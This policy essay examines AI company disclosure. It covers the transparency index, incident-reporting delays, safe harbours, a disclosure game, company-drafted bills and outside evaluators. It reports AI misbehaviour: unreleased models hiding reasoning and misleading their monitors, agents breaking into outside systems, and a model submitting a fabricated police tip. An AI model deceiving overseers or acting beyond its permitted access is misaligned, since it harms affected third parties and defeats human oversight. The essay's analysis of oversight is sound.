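The Foundation Model Transparency Index is the longest-running attempt to measure what AI companies disclose about themselves and their general-purpose models. For the 2025 edition, Wan and colleagues asked 100 yes-or-no questions about each of 13 companies. Of these, 34 covered the data, computing and labour that went into a model, 30 covered the model itself, and 36 covered its use and effects. Seven companies prepared their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every answer separately and agreed on 89% of them. Companies could then object or disclose more, which raised their scores by almost 10 points on average.

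The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta fell in the middle group, which averaged 36. The researchers suggest that these five want to avoid a very low ranking but have little reason to aim for a high one.

The answers about testing show where companies stop.

| What the company disclosed | Companies, out of 13 |
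|---|---|
| Results of capability tests, by the time of release | 12 |
| The outside parties it hired to evaluate risk | 5 |
| Results of pre-release risk tests, by the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence of how well its safeguards work | 3 |
| Code and prompts that let others repeat its capability tests | 2 |
| Code and prompts that let others repeat its risk tests | 1 |
| How far its training data overlapped with the test questions | 0 |

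A model that saw the test questions during training may score well without having the ability being tested. Twelve companies told the public that their models did well on tests, but none gave readers the information to rule this out.

Three times as many companies published capability results as published risk results. Wan and colleagues think this is because capability scores help to sell a model, while risk results could bring lawsuits. The index does not measure motives, and some companies may have run few risk tests, as in Dye's example. Either way, the gap is roughly what the theory predicts when companies face these commercial and legal incentives.

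The fall from the previous year's average of 58 is weaker evidence because the questions changed. Only 9 of the 100 stayed the same and several became stricter, so a company could have disclosed as much as before and still scored lower. Some companies did withdraw information, however. AI21 Labs, for example, published the computing power, energy use and carbon emissions of its training in 2024 but not in 2025. Companies also became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier. One company that declined said it was too busy, and another said it did not see itself as an AI developer.

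The third edition was still the latest when Exame's *Transparência das empresas de IA despenca de 58 para 40 pontos* (2026) reported on it in October 2026. It scored models on the market in May 2025, before California's law existed, so the results are better evidence of what companies disclose when American law leaves disclosure up to them than of current practice.

IBM answered almost everything, which is hard to explain if disclosure harms companies so much. It sells mainly to other businesses, which want documentation, and says its model cost about $10 million to build, so rivals would gain little by copying it. Wan and colleagues found that developers were most secretive about the models thought to have used the most computing power. That fits Verrecchia's account, in which companies disclose less when they have more to lose. But Wan and colleagues also stress that companies facing similar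 pressures made very different choices, which suggests that management matters as well.

Companies seem to face little penalty for staying silent. The Future of Life Institute, an AI safety organisation, ranked nine developers in July 2026, and four of them (Mistral, Alibaba, xAI and DeepSeek) did not answer its survey. Mistral came last and replied that the ranking did not suit its approach to developing models. According to the unravelling argument, a company in that position should hurry to prove its critics wrong.

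### The models the public does not see

The index examines models that people can use. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported for Axios on 24 November that Anthropic and OpenAI both had unreleased models far more powerful than anything they sold. More than two dozen people familiar with the companies' internal debates told her that these models were difficult, and perhaps impossible, to control in tests. Some of the models hid their reasoning or wrote misleading explanations for the people monitoring them. Employees disagreed about whether researchers could solve the problem, and some wanted to stop training new models.

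OpenAI told Axios that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might hold back even if doing so hurt the company. It also said it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. In the replies Axios quoted, neither company disputed that the internal models were much stronger.

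More than two dozen sources are harder to dismiss than one or two, particularly when they come from two competing companies. But readers cannot tell how many had used the models and how many had only heard about them, and some who described the debates worked outside the companies. Worried people are also more likely to call a reporter. "Far more powerful" could mean a large jump in every field or in a few, and the report gives no test scores to show which. The claims about models hiding their reasoning are more specific, so an outside tester with access could check them.

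The companies had already shown the public some of what these models could do. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, and OpenAI used an unreleased model to help produce hundreds of mathematical results. The public learned from these announcements that the companies had models much better than the ones they sold. Employees who did not want their names published gave the fullest account of how hard the models were to control.

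According to Business Today's *Stop training new models*, one idea under discussion is to let outsiders use the most advanced systems only through specific applications for business, science and mathematics. A company that kept a model entirely in-house would not have to publish a release-day report on it.

### Concealing an incident and failing to notice one

Companies may also be silent because they do not know what their models have done. One way to distinguish this from concealment is to measure separately how long a developer takes to detect an incident and how long it then takes to tell someone.

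| Case in 2026 | Event | Developer detects it | Time to detection | Detection to notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7 to 9 days | None needed; Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July |
| Claude sends police a false murder tip | 18 July | 28 September | 72 days | 9 days |
| Early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system | January | Wider search, after a first one in July | At least 6 months | Public by mid-September, so probably 6 weeks or less |

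In the police case, Anthropic had a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On a Philadelphia police page that collects information about unsolved murders, the model submitted a made-up sighting. Anthropic had told the model never to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The police system treated the tip as spam, so no detective saw it. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* (2026) reports that the police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable.

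Almost 90% of that delay came before Anthropic knew about the tip. A shorter reporting deadline would have affected only the last nine days, because the state deadlines start when a developer learns of or suspects an incident. The state laws would not have covered this harmless tip anyway, and they require developers to notify the state rather than the victim.

The January break-in suggests how easily a developer can miss an incident involving its own models. Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of tests in which its models might have reached the internet and found three break-ins, according to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*. A wider search then found a fourth, which was older than the three Anthropic had just announced.

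Safeguards can fail unnoticed too. Anthropic discovered that it had run 133 million conversations with contractors without its filters against bioweapons requests, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. The company thinks it very unlikely that this created real danger, but it raised its February estimate of the risk its models pose from "very low" to "low". It also said the discovery made it more likely that there were "other, similar issues unknown to us". An official who read the February report would have been misinformed, even though the company believed what it wrote.

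These cases suggest that failure to notice is the larger cause of delay, but they are a biased sample. An incident that a company successfully hid would not appear in the table. The detection dates also come mostly from the companies, which have an interest in claiming they noticed late. And a company chooses how many of its records to search, so a late discovery can result from a decision not to look very hard.

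Companies also sometimes withhold details for other people's sake. Anthropic left the names of the organisations involved out of its 9 October account of the police tip and several other incidents at the request of some of them, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*. The Trump administration said the same day that it now required developers to notify affected parties.

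Concealment better explains the gaps in what companies publish about capabilities. A developer that runs a test before release normally knows the result and decides whether to publish it. Legislators can address this by requiring developers to publish results. To shorten the delay before an incident comes to light, they would have to require developers to keep records and search them.

### Proposals for reporting on internal use

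The state laws require summaries of internal risk but specify little about what those summaries should contain. Charnock and colleagues, researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety research in Berkeley, propose a list of questions to fill this gap. Their questions focus on models that do "privileged tasks" inside a company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the systems on which the company builds its models. The questions also cover publicly available models, because a released model can do just as much damage with privileged access.

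| Subject | What the developer would report | Objection | Proposed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How internal models differ from released ones; scores on tests of AI research skill | Reveals strategy and may speed up a race | Tell regulators first; publish later or in general terms |
| Use | Which tasks models do; how long they work unsupervised | Reveals working methods and invites scrutiny | Publish a summary; give details to trusted outsiders |
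| Safeguards | How the company monitors models and tests that monitoring | Helps attackers, or the models themselves, evade it | Redact public versions; send sensitive documents securely |
| Governance | Who has access; which uses the company forbids | Embarrasses companies with weak procedures | Let outsiders keep their reviews confidential |

If companies will not answer everything, the researchers would start with four questions: which worrying behaviours the company watches for and how it would respond, how its internal models differ from its public ones, what safeguards it has in place, and what share of changes to the training process a human expert reviews. A company would report every 90 days, or sooner if its use of internal models changed significantly.

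Asking both companies how their unreleased models differ from their public ones would have directly addressed the claims in the Axios report. A signed answer to a regulator would also be more useful than a spokesperson's statement, because California bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk.

The researchers acknowledge several of the proposal's weaknesses. Pressure to publish could discourage companies from examining themselves closely, which is Dye's problem again. A duty to report every significant change could produce rushed reports. The researchers do not estimate how much staff and money the proposal would require, although they expect most of it to be needed at the start. Above all, outsiders would find it hard to check companies' answers.

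Charnock and colleagues reply that developers have only weak incentives to mislead, because a written record could later count against them. This seems too optimistic, since the record deters a lie only if someone is likely to expose the lie, and a company can mislead without lying by being vague. A claim such as "Our internal models show moderate improvements in some domains" would be hard to prove false.

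Two examples support the case for outside access. A researcher from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI later gave METR access to their most capable internal models for a joint assessment of risk. Both exercises required the companies' consent, so a company with something to hide could have refused.

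### Safe harbours

A government could instead make candid reports less damaging to the companies that file them by offering a safe harbour, a legal promise not to use such a report against the company, or to limit its use. In Verrecchia's example, a safe harbour that cut the cost of disclosure from 20 to 10 would halve the number of silent developers.

American aviation has had such an arrangement since the 1970s. Pilots can report their own mistakes to a system that NASA runs, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them, generally waives the penalty for an inadvertent violation if the pilot files within ten days. The waiver does not cover accidents or crimes. The FAA gives up punishing some careless pilots, and in exchange investigators learn about near misses that no one else would have reported.

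The American state laws give AI developers weaker protection by exempting incident reports from public-records requests. An attorney general could still use a report to build a case against the company, so its lawyers have reason to make the report as brief as the law allows.

The main objection to a safe harbour is that it can protect people who deserve punishment. A company might release a reckless product, report the damage promptly and claim protection. Victims could lose evidence they need in court. A narrower safe harbour would protect only the report, so prosecutors and victims could still use the underlying facts if they obtained them elsewhere. It would also exclude deliberate misconduct and late reports. Each exception makes the safe harbour fairer to victims but less reassuring to the company's lawyers, who have to decide on the first day whether an incident was careless or reckless.

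A pilot who reports a mistake mainly worries about losing a licence, which the regulator controls. An AI developer also worries that customers will leave or its shares will fall if a report leaks, and no regulator can promise that this won't happen. A safe harbour is therefore likely to work best for confidential reports of near misses, where legal exposure is a large part of the risk of reporting.

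Giving companies some protection when they report promptly might also make them more willing to look for problems. At present, a developer that searches its old records may find evidence for a lawsuit against itself, and protection would reduce that risk. The search would still take staff time, so a company that expected to find nothing might not bother unless a law required it.

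## Why some companies ask for mandatory rules

A safe harbour reduces the legal risk of disclosing damaging results. A law can also penalise companies for withholding them, and some of the companies that would have to obey such a law have asked Congress to pass one. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules in September 2026, and by October Anthropic was showing lawmakers a bill of its own. A company can sensibly want a law that requires it to publish damaging results, even if it would be reluctant to do so alone.

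### A game between two developers

Suppose developers A and B must each decide whether to publish everything they know about their models' dangerous capabilities. The table shows their payoffs in invented units, with A's first.

| | B discloses | B conceals |
|---|---|---|
| A discloses | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A conceals | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If both companies disclose, customers and officials trust the industry more and each company earns 3. If both conceal, each earns 2. If only one discloses, it earns 0 and its rival earns 4, because the company that discloses faces lawsuits and scrutiny while its rival studies the results.

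If B discloses, A gets 4 by concealing and only 3 by disclosing. If B conceals, A gets 2 by concealing and nothing by disclosing. A therefore does better by concealing whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both conceal and get 2, although each would get 3 if both disclosed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Neither company can escape it by disclosing alone, but both would gain from a law that required them both to disclose.

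The law needs a penalty large enough to make disclosing the better choice. If a company that conceals expects to lose p, concealing is worth 4 − p against a rival that discloses and 2 − p against one that conceals. When p is above 2, disclosing is better in both cases. When p is between 1 and 2, each company would disclose only if it expected the other to, so they could end up either both disclosing or both concealing.

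The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of getting caught. If officials catch one breach in four, the fine has to exceed 8, which is twice the most a company can earn in the game.

American fines look small by this standard. With the same one-in-four chance, California's maximum fine of $1 million for a violation is an expected cost of $250,000. For a developer with $500 million in revenue, the threshold for the heavier duties, staying silent would be profitable if it were worth more than 0.05% of a year's revenue. Anthropic spent $2.11 million, more than twice California's maximum, on federal lobbying between July and September 2026, according to Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026). Under the much higher European ceiling, a company with $20 billion in revenue could expect to lose up to $150 million at the same rate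 of detection.

Small fines may still be enough for some duties, such as publishing a safety plan, because a failure to publish would almost certainly be detected. They may not be enough to stop a company from leaving a test result out of a report, since hardly anyone outside the company could tell.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a version of this argument in June 2025. According to CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'*, he wrote that the leading companies already published their safety policies, but their incentive to do so might change as models became more powerful. In the game, that would mean a larger reward for being the only company to conceal. If the reward rose from 4 to 6, the expected penalty would have to exceed 3, and the fine would have to exceed 12.

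### Other reasons to want a law

The game shows that a company could want regulation for an honest reason, but its motives could also be less public-spirited. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries often acquire regulation for their own benefit, which critics call regulatory capture. One way to tell these motives apart is to look at which provisions a company asks for and what it does when it cannot get them.

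| Motive | What the company would probably seek | What would count against this motive |
|---|---|---|
| One national rule in place of many | A federal law that displaces state laws | Support for demanding state laws, even when they differ |
| Protection from stricter rules | Narrow powers for officials and low fines | Support for powers that no government yet has |
| Burdens that smaller rivals cannot carry | The same duties for companies of every size | Thresholds that exempt small companies |
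| Concern about risk | New duties that cost the company something, with outside checks | Loss of interest once public pressure fades |

OpenAI's conduct is evidence of the first motive. In its 2025 *Letter to Governor Newsom on harmonized regulation*, OpenAI asked California to align state rules with national and global standards. Anthropic also prefers federal rules to a "patchwork", but it endorsed SB 53, arguing that AI would advance before Washington reached agreement (Anthropic, 2025).

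The argument about smaller rivals is harder to support. In *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) quotes Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, as saying that stricter rules could create a "moat" around established companies, because newer ones would have to pay for staff, monitoring technology and review committees. OpenAI made a similar point in 2025, when it wanted fewer state rules. But both companies' proposals exempt small developers, so the rivals most at risk are those just large enough to be covered or growing towards the threshold.

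Kimura added that such rules might also be necessary. The economist Bruce Yandle described a similar mix of motives in 1983, when he observed that Baptists supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales for moral reasons and bootleggers supported them for profit. Self-interested support does not make a law bad, but it is a good reason to check the law's details.

### What OpenAI asked for

On 9 September, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, set out the company's position in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026). He asked Congress to pass "mandatory, capability-based" rules before it adjourned. The rules would include common tests, independent assessments, stronger cybersecurity, incident reports and shared measures of how close AI is to improving itself without human help. They would apply only to the few well-resourced laboratories that build the most capable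 systems.

Lehane also wanted the law to require developers to monitor their models for behaviour that violates human intent. If a model under development broke through another organisation's security and reached protected systems or confidential information, the developer would have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. The notification rule would have covered the attack on Hugging Face, but Hugging Face already knew of the break-in by the time OpenAI detected it, so the monitoring requirement would have mattered more.

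OpenAI changed its position on state regulation. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that it lobbied against SB 53 in 2025 and in August 2026 asked California to extend the law to cover monitoring models during training and testing. In his post, Lehane lists SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported" and endorses four more California bills. He says the company had not previously backed some of these four and reconsidered because of the recent jump in capabilities.

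OpenAI was also under pressure. On the day of Lehane's post, Senator Josh Hawley sent the company 16 questions about the Hugging Face attack and accused it of having been "reckless", according to Reuters' *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). The timing makes it hard to tell whether OpenAI had sincerely changed its mind or was trying to get ahead of an investigation.

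The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* argues that a well-resourced laboratory already does everything OpenAI wants the law to require. If so, the law would require OpenAI to change little. The law could still be useful, because a company can drop a voluntary practice whenever it becomes inconvenient.

A more serious criticism concerns OpenAI's *A blueprint for democratic governance of frontier AI* (2026), the earlier plan behind the call. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that the blueprint specified the preemption of state laws far more fully than the thresholds, measurement methods and assessors the system would depend on. Congress could displace state laws in a day, but a working system of assessment might take years to build, and in the meantime companies could face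 weaker rules than they do now.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Anthropic's position has moved further. In July 2025 it wanted little more than published safety plans and test summaries, and it called rigid government standards "especially counterproductive", according to SD Times' *Anthropic proposes transparency framework for frontier AI development*. Eleven months later, Anthropic (2026) proposed in its *Advanced AI Framework* that governments have some way to block dangerous models.

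The framework would cover developers that train models with more than 10^25 operations, the same threshold as the EU's, and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. The spending test would include a rich laboratory that had not yet sold much. Developers would publish a risk report every six months, and it would also cover any internal model substantially riskier than those on sale. An independent evaluator would read the unredacted report, question the company and publish a review. Fines would rise with repeated violations and with worldwide revenue, the kind of penalty needed in the two-developer game.

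In October Anthropic turned these ideas into a draft bill, which Politico obtained. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* and Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) describe how it would work:

1. Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department periodically examine each developer and its models. The developer may pay them, as long as the fee does not depend on the result.
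2. An evaluator who finds an "imminent enumerated risk" tells the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment.
3. The department can ask a federal judge in Washington, DC to halt the model. It has to show a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm above the state laws' thresholds for catastrophe, 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage.
4. The risk has to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control.

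Under the draft bill, no other federal agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Officials would apparently have needed a judge's order to impose June's restrictions on Anthropic's models, so the bill would both give the government a new power and protect Anthropic from a repeat of those restrictions.

The draft would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosure, third-party audits and critical incident reporting, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*. Under the framework, Congress should displace state laws only if the federal law matched or exceeded the framework's strongest measures. Whether the draft does so is debatable. One enforcement option in the framework let an agency act when a developer had skipped a required report or given an evaluator too little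 access, but the draft's power to halt a model, as Politico described it, depends on imminent mass harm.

In Reuters, Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but "weaker" than the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. That bill would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*.

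### Promises to host resident evaluators

Companies can also allow outside inspection without waiting for Congress. On 12 September Amodei promised to place outside evaluators inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same. Signatories to the White House accord later that month committed to less. They agreed to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

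Anthropic first named the consulting firm Accenture as an evaluator. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that resident evaluators should have no other significant business with the company they assess.

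Anthropic's arrangement with METR is more convincing. Six METR researchers received company laptops, office space and nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic gave up the right to block their reports. It can ask for redactions only in narrow categories, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

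An earlier METR study, separate from this promise, shows what researchers can learn from such access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reported that, after about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, the researchers estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year before. Anthropic's redactions prevented METR from publishing more detailed estimates. The company allowed the finding to be published shortly before it sold shares to the public. That may have taken some courage, although investors might also have liked the news.

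OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November, and their terms are tighter.

| Assessor | Task | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against the company, and whether it would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI chooses which staff they may interview |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | One run in the first phase |
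| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; no publication of results about internal-only models |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Sydney Von Arx, founder of an AI safety research group, complained that none of the assessors could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that OpenAI had the final say over much of what the assessors could investigate. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but pointed out that none of them would check whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments.

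OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Assessors may ask to speak to other employees, but some staff may hesitate to talk. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that in October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called mishandling of sensitive information, and that two of them believed they were dismissed for their contact with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputes this.

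The two companies made similar promises on the same day, and Anthropic has come much closer to keeping its promise. Uneven results are to be expected when companies face no penalty for breaking a promise. OpenAI also had more to lose from openness at the time. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported that California sued OpenAI over dozens of alleged losses of control in the week it announced the agreements.

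### Lobbying and campaign money

Other parts of the industry oppose much of this regulation, and lobbying spending is a poor guide to which companies support it. According to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026), Nvidia reported spending $2.15 million in the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million. All three were company records, though Google regularly spends more than $3 million a quarter. The filings list the topics but not which side each company took. Anthropic was promoting its own framework at the time, so at least some of the money paid for lobbying in favour of regulation.

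Campaign spending was much larger, and its purpose was clearer. Two networks of super PACs opposed each other over AI in the 2026 midterms. Super PACs are committees that can spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot coordinate with candidates.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Backers include | Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, both investors; OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman | Anthropic |
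| Stated aim | A single national framework | More government oversight of AI |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled when reported | 10 of 17 |

NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* reports the spending and results. Leading the Future has the better success rate, but it backed many candidates in safe seats. Its best-known victory was the defeat of Alex Bores, who wrote New York's RAISE Act, in a June Democratic primary. It spent $8 million opposing him, and Public First spent $15 million supporting him. Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, won a seat in Congress with Public First's help.

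Political spending did not reliably win agreement either. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on Byron Donalds, who was elected governor of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that its funders opposed. After the Bores race, protests from OpenAI's employees led Brockman, the company's president, to withdraw a planned gift of $25 million. He had already given the same amount, which The Next Web points out was his own money, so he was paying to oppose state AI laws in the same year that OpenAI endorsed several.

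Leading the Future (2025) says it wants a "smart, clear, and consistent" national framework that creates jobs and protects users. *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025) reports that the group opposed the RAISE Act as part of a patchwork of "uninformed, and bureaucratic state laws" that it said would slow American progress and help China. Meta has set up two committees to back candidates who support AI innovation, one of which aims partly to counter state-level regulation (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*).

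Supporters of open models, whose weights anyone can download, worry instead that safety rules could become a way to restrict them. OpenAI signed an open letter defending open models, and Lehane argues against using safety rules this way because most of these models compete on cost, control and speed rather than at the frontier. Open models are particularly difficult to monitor because a developer cannot see what strangers do with copies on their own computers.

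These opponents don't need to win many elections, because 41 senators are enough to block a bill. A spokesman for Leading the Future said that AI regulation "cannot pass without 60 votes in the Senate".

### The charge of capture

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), the advocacy group that criticised SB 53 as too permissive, sets out six minimum conditions for a federal law in *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*. Comparing the companies' proposals with these conditions is one way to test whether the proposals mainly serve the companies.

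| ARI's condition | OpenAI's September call | Anthropic's framework and draft bill |
|---|---|---|
| Developers do not set safety standards alone | Wants shared public standards; leaves most details open | Developers write their own safety plans; outsiders review the risks |
| Government sets and enforces binding standards | Mandatory, but names no penalties | Mandatory; the framework ties fines to revenue |
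| Models pass substantive tests, with public results | Common tests | Tests for four kinds of risk, with published summaries but no set pass mark |
| A clear procedure can stop a release | Wants rules on when to slow or stop; gives no procedure | A judge can halt a model over imminent mass harm |
| Independent checks, supplied by government at first | Independent assessors and a stronger CAISI | Private evaluators, whom developers may pay |
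| Narrow preemption, and only by a strong federal law | States act until Congress adopts a national standard | The framework agrees; the draft overrides three kinds of state rule |

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI meets all six conditions. Anthropic goes further on penalties and evaluators, while OpenAI's call for mandatory rules is too general to judge on several points. Both fall short on the first condition, which matters most for preventing regulatory capture, because a company that writes its own standard can write one it already meets.

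ARI's conditions are demanding, and ARI says no existing law or proposal requires developers' safety practices to be adequate. The conditions are also not wholly independent of the companies, since the one on preemption repeats several phrases from Anthropic's framework almost word for word. Anthropic's agreement with that condition therefore proves little.

The proposals are stricter than current state law in some ways and looser in at least one. The evaluators Anthropic proposes would judge the risks themselves, whereas an Illinois auditor mainly judges compliance. No state can halt a model in the way the draft allows. But the framework gives developers 15 days to report an incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. If the draft keeps the 15-day deadline, preemption would loosen the reporting rule in those two states.

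The companies deny that they are writing rules for their own benefit. Lehane says that frontier laboratories now largely set their own rules, and that public standards would reduce the concentration of power. Anthropic told Bloomberg that its bill would let the federal government "block or deter dangerous deployments" (*Anthropic pitches AI safety bill to lawmakers*). Both replies have some merit, since a company interested only in avoiding oversight would be unlikely to propose letting a judge shut down its product.

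Congress could test these motives by removing the preemption of state laws from the bill and keeping the audits, the revenue-based fines and the power to halt a model. A company worried mainly about risk, or about rivals that conceal information, should still support the bill, but one that wanted relief from state laws would probably lose interest.

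## Why governments may not want to know, or to tell

Even when companies ask for disclosure rules, a government must be willing to write and enforce them. Governments can demand information from AI developers, but they also use AI for defence, spying and hacking. Citizens, companies and rival states would like to know what those systems can do. Officials therefore have reasons not to demand information from developers, and other reasons to keep what they learn secret.

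### Reasons not to ask

American officials most often give China as the reason. In May 2026 President Trump postponed signing an order on testing AI models because he worried that it could weaken America's technological lead, according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (2026). Less than two weeks later, he signed a voluntary version that gives the government up to 30 days with a model. An earlier draft reportedly gave it 90, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

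Fear of China is a better reason to oppose delaying a model than to oppose reporting on it. A company could lose most of its lead over a rival during a 90-day review, but a quarterly report takes some staff time and the company can keep training while it writes one.

Officials also worry about the economy. When the heads of several AI companies called for a slower pace in September, WLRN reported that Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) argues that most leading AI companies carry more debt relative to their income than most other industries would tolerate. A government announcement that a leading model was unsafe could therefore frighten lenders as well as customers. The evidence for this motive is indirect, because officials talk about protecting the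 industry, not about hiding test results to protect share prices.

A government also needs people to read what companies send. CAISI, the main federal testing body, lost two directors within four months. In *Letter to Commerce on CAISI*, Representative Ro Khanna (2026) complained that the first had lasted four days and the second three months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that Trump's order relies on existing budgets, which leaves unclear who will pay for some of the new work.

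Agencies compete for this work too. In June, officials told CAISI to pause its public reports on AI models while other agencies set up the new testing scheme, according to a Wall Street Journal report that Gizmodo summarised. Some officials thought the order gave a new group the job CAISI was already doing. Congress has similar disputes. A framework in the Senate Commerce Committee stalled after Senator Maria Cantwell and Anthropic objected, according to Transformer's *A secret AI framework won't work*, while the sponsor of the rival FRONTIER Act was seeking a vote in a House committee.

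### The official who would rather not know

An official who learns of a danger has to act or take the blame later. The political scientist Kent Weaver argued in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* (1986) that politicians often care more about avoiding blame than about winning credit, because voters notice losses more than gains.

Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model left on the market has a 50% chance of causing a disaster. Stopping the model would cause her 40 units of political trouble. A disaster would bring her 100 units if she had known about the danger in advance, and 30 if she had not.

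If she orders a test and it reveals the danger, she would lose 0.5 × 100 = 50 on average by leaving the model alone, so she would rather stop it and lose 40. Her expected loss is therefore 0.1 × 40 = 4 if she tests and 0.1 × 0.5 × 30 = 1.5 if she doesn't. She is better off not testing, although the public would be safer if she did.

She would order the test only if the blame she would face for a disaster she had never tested for rose above 80. A law that made testing part of her job could raise it that far, and so could a widely reported accident that made ignorance a poor excuse. In October, Jay Clayton, who leads the president's AI task force, said Americans "want to know the government is the cop on the beat", according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the 'Cop on the Beat'* (2026). An official who has said that in public will find it harder to plead ignorance.

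### The administration's case

Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. In it he credits American leadership in AI to the industry's talent and to the government's refusal "to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". He also accepts that advanced AI creates new national security problems, and he wants agencies to address them by working with companies rather than licensing them.

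Other officials have expanded on this argument. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security", according to S&P Global (2026). Scott Kupor, vice chair of the task force, said that slowing down at home would not stop America's adversaries from advancing. But he also said the government would not simply wait for companies to report that they had done their work, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

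The strongest argument against mandatory disclosure is that companies cooperate faster and more candidly when they are not preparing for a legal fight, and that the government can use existing laws against anyone who causes harm. Secret tests also have an advantage over public ones, because developers cannot train a model to pass them and foreign hackers cannot learn from them which skills worry the government most.

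The Congressional Research Service points out that a voluntary scheme has gaps if major developers decline to take part. A developer with an alarming result has the most reason to decline, even though the government most needs information from that developer.

### The reporting duty that ended in January 2025

The federal government once required reports. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 directed the Commerce Department to collect them under the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct and survey industry for national defence. Anyone who wilfully refuses to answer such a survey risks a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both.

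| | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Executive Order 14409 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Compulsory | Voluntary |
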